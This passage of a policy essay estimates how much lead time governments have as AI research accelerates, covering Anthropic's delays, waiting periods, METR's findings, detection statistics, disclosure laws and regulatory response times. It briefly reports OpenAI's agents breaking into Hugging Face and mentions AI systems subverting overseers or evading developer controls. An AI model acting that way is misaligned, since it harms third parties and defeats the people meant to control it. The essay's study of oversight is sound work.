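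People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a calendar gap as a fixed gap in capability. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, notes that as progress speeds up, the same number of months between a company's internal and public models represents a larger difference in capability. A three-month gap contains six months of progress at the old pace if the speedup is 2x, and two and a half years' worth if it is 10x. An official who tries the public models and makes the usual allowance for what the companies are holding back will underestimate the internal models by more each month.

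### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No safety incident had prompted the delay, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented it as one of several voluntary steps towards rules that should bind the whole industry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company wanted more time to improve its safeguards and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

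Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or at most about 7% of the delay's length. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The rest disappears because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing research. Its researchers and AI agents can keep testing better training methods during the delay, and the January run can use what they find. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 24% more out of the same chips. The company can also use the chips intended for pretraining to run experiments or improve its existing models. The next model therefore comes later but should be better than one from a November run.

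According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, limiting training compute leads to rapid progress later if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been. A short pause in pretraining seems to meet both conditions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised a less charitable possibility, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. In that case, even two or three days may be an overestimate.

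The six weeks were still useful for security work, which runs largely on calendar time. Anthropic moved staff into security during the delay, and the Straits Times reports that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The people protecting the next model's weights also had six more weeks to prepare before there were weights to steal. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he is describing how much rivals can gain. A government that added six weeks to its estimate of the lead time would overestimate it by almost six weeks.

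### Waiting before a new model may do research

The essay's other proposal would slow the feedback loop more directly by making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own.

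Amodei's case for a waiting period starts from the fact that companies can use AI to improve AI to varying degrees. For years, they have had models filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips. Models might one day build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei considers dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period sets a limit between these uses without requiring a regulator to sort research tasks into safe and unsafe ones. Amodei argues that even 14 days prevents the fastest loop, in which a new model starts work on the next one immediately, and gives people more time to study the new model first. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, agrees that a wait this short would limit the recursive part of the process.

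In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are this short because the company keeps doing research during each wait with its best deployed model, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

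For example, suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the older model as it would have done in 48 days with the new one, so it loses 12 days. The loss recurs with every model, so after ten models it would total 120 days, which is longer than a single waiting period.

Häggström made a simpler estimate by assuming six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control, with no progress during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would delay research by 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. If research continues during the waits and each model makes it 25% faster than the last did, the total delay is only 17 days. It would be 37 days if each new model made research about 1.8 times as fast.

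In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting leads to a loss of about 2.6 days when the wait is short and 2.1 when it is long. A likely reason is that a long wait also slows the arrival of better models, so the deployed model doesn't fall as far behind.

A wait of fixed length has more effect as the pace rises. Sixty days contain about four months of effective research time at 2x and twenty months at 10x, so the deployed model would be much more out of date at the faster pace. Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod in this sense. The wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each trip round the loop doubled software quality, and older models contributed nothing in the meantime, a 60-day minimum would keep the pace below 2.3 times its initial value, and a 14-day minimum would keep it just below ten times. Older models do contribute, so the real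 limit would be looser, by an amount that depends on how far each model surpasses the last.

Lifland's estimates come from the same family of models as Gould and Bostock's, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. They do show how the delay depends on the end point:

| Waiting period | Source | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
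| 14 days | Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |

Later end points move further because more generations of models come before them. But for a government whose trigger is the Superhuman AI Researcher, only the delay after that milestone adds to the lead time. Based on Lifland's figures, that delay is roughly one and a half to three months for the longer wait and two weeks for the shorter one, although differences between medians are only a rough guide. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues more generally that a pause which ends before the critical period may not lengthen that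 period and may even shorten it. The essay favors brakes that a government can tighten as it learns more, and a waiting period of adjustable length would be one.

The details of the rule could change these numbers a lot. Lifland assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a series of small updates might not be covered. annawang would start the wait when the company files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and would let the company keep training those weights during it. If training had to stop too, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate during the pause, much as they can during Anthropic's delay.

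Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the "extra year or two" described in the September essay. That seems right on their figures, since 126 days is about a third of a year. A longer wait would help more. The AI Futures Project has suggested one version, in which only AI that is at least nine months old could do or assist with AI research.

### How to state a lead time

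A lead time is usable only if it comes with its clock, the speedup path it assumes, and the milestone and end point it connects. "Six weeks of delay" has a clock but no end point, so it can be compatible with a postponement of two or three days. "AI is two years from danger" lacks a clock and a path. A complete statement for the closed-form model would be that going from twice to ten times the pace before automation mattered takes 6.7 calendar months, or about 27 months of effective research time, if AI already does all the research, λ is 1.40, r is 1.39 and software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at the old pace.

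## How long it takes to notice that a milestone has been passed

The examples so far allow four months between a company reaching a milestone and officials having evidence they trust. In that time the company has to measure the change and report it, outsiders have to check the figures, and officials have to accept them. The best guide to how long this takes is METR's autumn 2026 investigation into whether the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled.

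### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of the number and would not have been surprised by either 1.3 times or 3 times.

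The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR had scores for both public and unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

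That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A reader with only the published data could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely accelerated.

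METR's confidence is based largely on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative because it said the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

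It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thinks other non-AI causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

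If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. The same adjustment turns METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 into roughly 1.2 to 2.6. A trigger set at a doubled pace is therefore nearly met if it counts all of the acceleration, but is further off if it counts only AI's share.

Anthropic's own threshold has a version of this problem. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the policy in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra,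 who works at METR but not on METR's investigation, compared the policy with METR's findings and thought the company had already met the threshold.

Forecasts were no substitute for measurement, since the AI Futures Project's August forecasts had given such a fast pace very little chance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

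### Other explanations for the same curve

A government watching for AI research automation to speed up progress might see a real acceleration that has another cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-time gain from large-scale reasoning training a year or so after OpenAI, and coding agents contributed little to the speedup.

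METR's account allows for this in late 2025, but not as the main cause a year later. A one-time gain from better training should leave the slope at its new level, whereas a feedback loop should keep making it steeper. Results from several more models would probably show which explanation is right, but waiting for them adds months to the detection lag.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit a single jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had rejected a jump with no change of slope, but a jump with a smaller change is harder to exclude. It would put the acceleration well below a doubling.

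*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. A milestone defined by benchmark scores and one defined by real research work could therefore be passed at very different times. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which METR limited to well-specified tasks, calling the link to wider ability uncertain.

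### What the public could see

Outsiders had much less evidence. Epoch AI's index showed no new speedup by August 2026, and a result above the trend came only in November, a year after the slope at Anthropic had changed. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step up, with no lasting change in the rate. The scores of internal models make that argument hard to sustain.

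An earlier acceleration was also slow to become clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which had appeared in 2024. People still disagree about when the trend changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Epoch's date as early 2024, while nostalgebraist puts the change in mid-to-late 2024. In spring 2026, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

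The most striking signal is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The public learned of this change nine months after it happened.

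A jump in capabilities might have little to do with automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone rules it out. That seems fair, because the timing fits and a one-time catch-up requires no new mechanism.

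Loss also leaves out a large part of what companies do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could speed up greatly at that stage without changing the loss curve.

OpenAI's loss breaks its trend, but Epoch's index and METR's own capability index do not, and this disagreement remains unexplained. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in a note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. The problem may get worse, since Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of questions that its models get wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant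 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How long a change takes to stand out from noise

Some delay is unavoidable even when figures are reported honestly and promptly, because one good month could be luck. A standard statistical method for this is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page devised in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running score, which never goes below zero. The score rises after a month that looks more like the new, faster rate and falls after one that looks more like the old rate. The test signals a change when the score passes a set level.

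A higher level means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. When false alarms are rare, the average wait is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(T) / I

T is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the information in each observation, meaning how strongly a typical one favours the new rate over the old. If the observations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and their average shifts by δ, then I = δ²/(2σ²).

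Suppose an index has been rising by 1.17 points a month (14 a year), about the recent trend on Epoch's index, and the pace then doubles to 2.33 points a month. The increase, δ, is about 1.17. A government that accepts one false alarm in five years sets T at 60 months, and ln(60) is 4.09. If monthly noise is 1 point, each month provides 0.68 units of information and detection takes 4.09/0.68, or about 6 months. If noise is 2 points, each month provides a quarter as much information and detection takes about 24 months.

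The formula overestimates the delay for such short intervals because it sets the alarm level so high that false alarms would actually be decades apart. Lowering the level until false alarms come once every five years gives the shorter delays in the last column.

| Speedup | Monthly noise | Delay by the formula | Delay with the alarm level tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 point | 6 months | 4 months |
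| 2x | 2 points | 24 months | 10 months |
| 1.4x | 1 point | 38 months | 13 months |

The real noise in the monthly gains is probably between 1 and 2 points. Scores rise when a company finishes a model and stay flat in between. If the index gains 14 points a year in four equal steps, the monthly gains have a standard deviation of about 1.65 points even with no error in the scores, and the tuned test takes around 8 months.

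The bottom row uses the 1.4x that METR got when it included all developers. If only one company accelerates, an index of the whole industry shows a smaller change, and by the formula, a change half as large takes four times as long to detect. This is a strong reason to collect data company by company.

Reducing noise in the data shortens the delay more than accepting more false alarms does. With noise of 1 point, accepting one false alarm a year instead of one in five years shortens the formula's delay from 6 months to 3.7. Reducing noise from 2 points to 1 shortens it from 24 months to 6. The internal measures that Anthropic redacted might be much less noisy than benchmark scores, in which case the company could notice a milestone months before anyone relying on the index.

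All these figures assume that the pace doubles overnight. If it rises gradually, the test takes longer, counting from the start of the rise, because the early months provide little information. But a government that has watched the rise from the beginning may need very little time to confirm the doubling once the pace reaches 2x.

### From the company's figures to the officials

What a company tells the public can differ from what it believes. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid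 slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Reports also come at intervals. Anthropic issued one in February and one in August. If it keeps to that schedule and a milestone is equally likely to be passed at any time, the next report will come three months later on average, and six months later at most.

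Each outside review took roughly three months. METR (2026) published its review of the February report on 8 May. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown this. A staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which METR investigated in August. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that Anthropic was already monitoring itself for signs of acceleration and shared some results privately.

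METR published its assessment of the August report on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Officials have not yet accepted or rejected the finding. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the unredacted text, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. A committee of MPs has little power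 over an American company, so this case may be a poor guide to how a regulator with legal powers would fare. A month after publication, the officials who had asked for the full report had still seen only the public evidence.

The total lag depends on when the pace doubled, which is unknown. If Anthropic crossed its threshold by 15 July, METR's finding came less than four months later, and there was still no official acceptance on 4 December, almost five months after 15 July. If the pace had already doubled when the slope changed in October 2025, METR took about thirteen months to detect it. If it doubled only in October 2026, METR detected it within weeks.

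Adding up the parts gives an estimate that doesn't depend on this one case:

| Part of the detection lag | Favourable | Unfavourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company measures | 4 months | 10 months | Doubled pace, tuned test, noise of 1 or 2 points |
| The company reports | None | 6 months | Reports every six months |
| Outsiders check | 3 months | 3 months | METR's two reviews |
| Officials accept | 1 month | Over 1 month | Still open a month after METR's finding |
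| Total | 8 months | Over 20 months | |

The parts can overlap, so a crossing in July could have become public in under four months. METR started work in August, before there was a finished conclusion to check, and Anthropic had been following the pace for some time. But that speed depended on a company inviting the investigators in and giving them what METR called unprecedented access. The four months in the earlier example therefore look optimistic for a government that starts from nothing. In the closed-form model, progress goes from twice to ten times the old pace in 6.7 months, so even the favourable total would be too long.

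### What companies would have to report

Continuous access to the right figures would remove most of the reporting lag and much of the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some measure how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time or what share of R&D spending goes to capital instead of people. Others concern oversight, such as how often companies let AI make high-stakes decisions, which permissions AI systems hold, and how often those systems subvert the people in charge. The paper recommends reading the metrics together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

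Companies could start with headcount, the distribution of computing power and the capital share, which are fairly easy to collect. Outsiders can estimate the first two from public sources. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report four metrics to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share.

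A government could learn a lot about automation and oversight from these four, but none of them measures the pace of progress. Industry totals would also hide a single company pulling ahead, as the 1.4x case shows. A government with a trigger based on pace would need at least the benchmark scores of each company's internal models and the dates staff began using them. It would probably also want the estimates of algorithmic progress, which are among the things Anthropic redacted.

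Existing laws require developers to disclose little about their pace of progress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest. Large developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Anthropic and METR both judged catastrophic risk to be low for the models of July 2026. Because the summary concerns only that risk, a company in the same position could truthfully report that it was low without mentioning that its pace of progress had doubled.

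As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Faster research doesn't count as an incident under either law.

In the European Union, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, but the main report to the regulator is due when the model reaches the market. A model that only the company's own researchers use may never reach the market, even if it does most of the work on its successor.

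Kwon and Casper (2026) identify three gaps in how American and European rules treat internal use. The rules are unclear about which internal systems they cover, they rely on one-time assessments although internal systems keep changing, and they leave regulators dependent on companies for information. California's quarterly summaries could be a starting point for closing the last two gaps. Officials there already receive the summaries in confidence, which would meet Anthropic's objection to publishing. If companies had to include the pace of progress in the summaries, the average wait for a report would fall from three months to about six weeks.

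## How long governments take to respond

The earlier example allowed six months between officials accepting the evidence and their measures taking effect. In practice, governments have taken between three days and five years to respond to technological dangers, depending mostly on whether they already had the legal power they needed.

### Deciding, authorising and implementing

Economists who study tax and interest-rate policy distinguish an inside lag, which ends when the government acts, from an outside lag, which runs from action to effect. A tax cut tends to have a long inside lag because a legislature has to pass it. A central bank can change interest rates in an afternoon, but the economy may take a year or more to respond fully.

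The inside lag includes the time needed to notice a problem, which is the detection lag here. The rest of it consists of deciding what to do and getting the legal authority to do it. The outside lag is the time needed to implement the measure. So:

response lag = deciding + authorising + implementing

Some economic policies have almost no inside lag, the delay between a shock and the government's action in response. When people lose their jobs, unemployment insurance pays them without a new vote because legislators authorised the payments years earlier. A trigger for AI policy is meant to work the same way.

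### New law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement nearly 32 months later, in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which chatbots and research agents are built on, began on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

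That figure is a little unfair to the legislators, because the original proposal barely dealt with such models. They wrote most of the relevant rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and agreed on them in about a year. Implementation took up more than half of the time since ChatGPT's release. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*), but the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking them until a year later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the last month before fines became possible.

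The strongest American proposal would also take a long time to come into force. Three members of the House of Representatives released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI progress. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after passage. The main exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would take effect almost at once.

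Passing a law also takes time. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it. If the next Congress takes eight months to pass the SAFE AI Act, as an earlier one did with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start in March 2029, 26 months after January 2027. Sarbanes-Oxley's best-known requirement, for checks on companies' internal financial controls, first applied to financial years ending in November 2004, 27 months after the law passed.

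Bills can also stall for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but put this requirement in an economic development bill. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers have been negotiating over that bill since 30 July. If they don't agree by 5 January, it expires. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft AI bill in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and followed it with the FRONTIER Act in July. By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

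California has been faster. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later, although it followed a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Even so, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the state as still choosing how to implement the law more than a year after passing it.

### Existing powers after the July break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how quickly governments act when they must rely on existing powers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within the month, so detection took very little time.

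| Date | Response | Months after mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Members of Congress introduce a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems | Under 1 |
| End of September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House | 2.5 |
| Mid-October | The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models | 3 |
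| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 4 |
| 3 December | The White House announces the accord's first deadlines | 4.5 |
| December or January | The Commission plans to open formal investigations | 5 to 6 |

Politicians made proposals almost immediately. The sponsors of the July bill cited the break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Four months passed before California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit begins the authorising stage, because the state must still persuade a judge before OpenAI has to do anything.

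The Commission had new powers but wasn't sure how far they reached. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers what happened. Some argue that its research exemption puts such testing outside the law. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, and Faisal writes that a decision to open proceedings could slip into January.

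How long an investigation takes depends greatly on whether the company resists, judging by two of the Commission's cases under another law, the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a TikTok feature that paid people to watch videos. TikTok suspended the feature two days later, and three and a half months into the case it made a binding promise to withdraw it. X contested the charges against it, and the Commission took almost two years to fine it. AI companies would have much more to lose from a limit on their research than TikTok did from dropping one feature, so they seem more likely to resist.

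The White House instead asked companies for promises. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that nine weeks later the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. The January deadline is about six and a half months after the break-in, which is quick compared with legislation. However, the promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

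A research automation milestone would probably get a slower response than the break-in did, because the break-in had a victim and a date, and no one disputed that it had happened. By contrast, a month after METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, British MPs were still asking to see the evidence.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type without a new law or a court's permission. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the type on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March.

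But this was the second crash, after one in Indonesia killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle the fault. In early December, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The response took three days counting from the second crash, 100 days from the FAA's analysis, and 135 days from the first crash. The FAA had the same legal authority throughout, and implementation took hours, so it spent nearly all of the extra time deciding. In December it had a statistical forecast and the manufacturer's promise of a repair, and by March there had also been a second crash, which new satellite data linked to the first.

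Officials who receive a warning about AI research would have an estimate of future danger from specialists, but no disaster would have happened yet, and the company would be saying that it was dealing with the problem. They might therefore wait months to use a power that could take effect within days, unless the government had already decided what evidence would be enough to use it.

Grounding a plane is also easier than slowing down research. The danger came from one aircraft type, so grounding it removed the danger even if airlines flew other planes instead. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took over most of the computing work. To reduce total research, a government would have to control how a company uses all its chips, which takes much longer to set up than a ban on one model.

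### What governments can prepare

Legal authority saves the most time, from about one year, judging by SB 53, to more than five, judging by the EU AI Act, but the wording of the power matters. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), licensed verifiers who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order. Representative Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes its emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

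A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets a more exact test for when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

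None of these emergency powers suits an early warning. A company whose research has doubled in pace isn't necessarily about to hurt anyone, so a government that acted at that point would probably lose in court. By the time the danger was imminent, most of the lead time would be gone. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would be a much better response to a milestone, but they are presumably among the measures that take effect only after 18 months. If Congress wants an early trigger, it would make sense for those limits to take effect as soon as the emergency powers do.

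Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a licensing proposal, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow government decision would delay the release. But the requirement would apply at release, and a software-driven acceleration would happen among models a company uses internally.

Governments can also draft a law in advance without passing it. British officials drafted a pandemic bill after a 2016 exercise simulating a severe flu outbreak. In March 2020 they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed six days after its introduction. Having a draft ready shortened the authorising stage, but it did not make ministers decide sooner. They had spent weeks debating whether to impose a lockdown.

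Governments can respond faster if they name the decision-makers in advance. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department lead on frontier AI, and that CAISI, which is part of Commerce, have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. IFP also wants CAISI to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year. All three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in Commerce, but the Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines. In a crisis, officials could lose weeks working out which of them is in charge. The nine weeks between the accord and its deadlines are a rough upper limit on the time a clear chain of command might save, since some of those weeks must have been spent on real bargaining.

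Evaluators inside companies would speed up both detection and response. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding auditors or supervisors in some AI companies and point to nuclear and banking regulation as models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators to test models even before a company uses them internally. The European Commission had sent its questions by mid-October and was still assessing the answers in early December, so an official on site might have saved it at least seven weeks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators could advise a government but have no power to act on its behalf.

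Verification technology takes the longest to prepare. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits on AI research within one country, but probably not between rival countries. Without better technology, rival countries would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. IFP describes several alternatives, such as metering a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work its chips are doing, or having inspectors rerun a small sample of the calculations to check that they match what the owner reported. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

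The nuclear precedent that IFP cites suggests that work on verification has to start early. The Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959 and launched the first pair of satellites in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force. If verification for AI also took four years, a government that waited for a milestone before starting would finish far too late under any of the shorter forecasts. IFP wants to start now with shared test hardware, prizes and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify.

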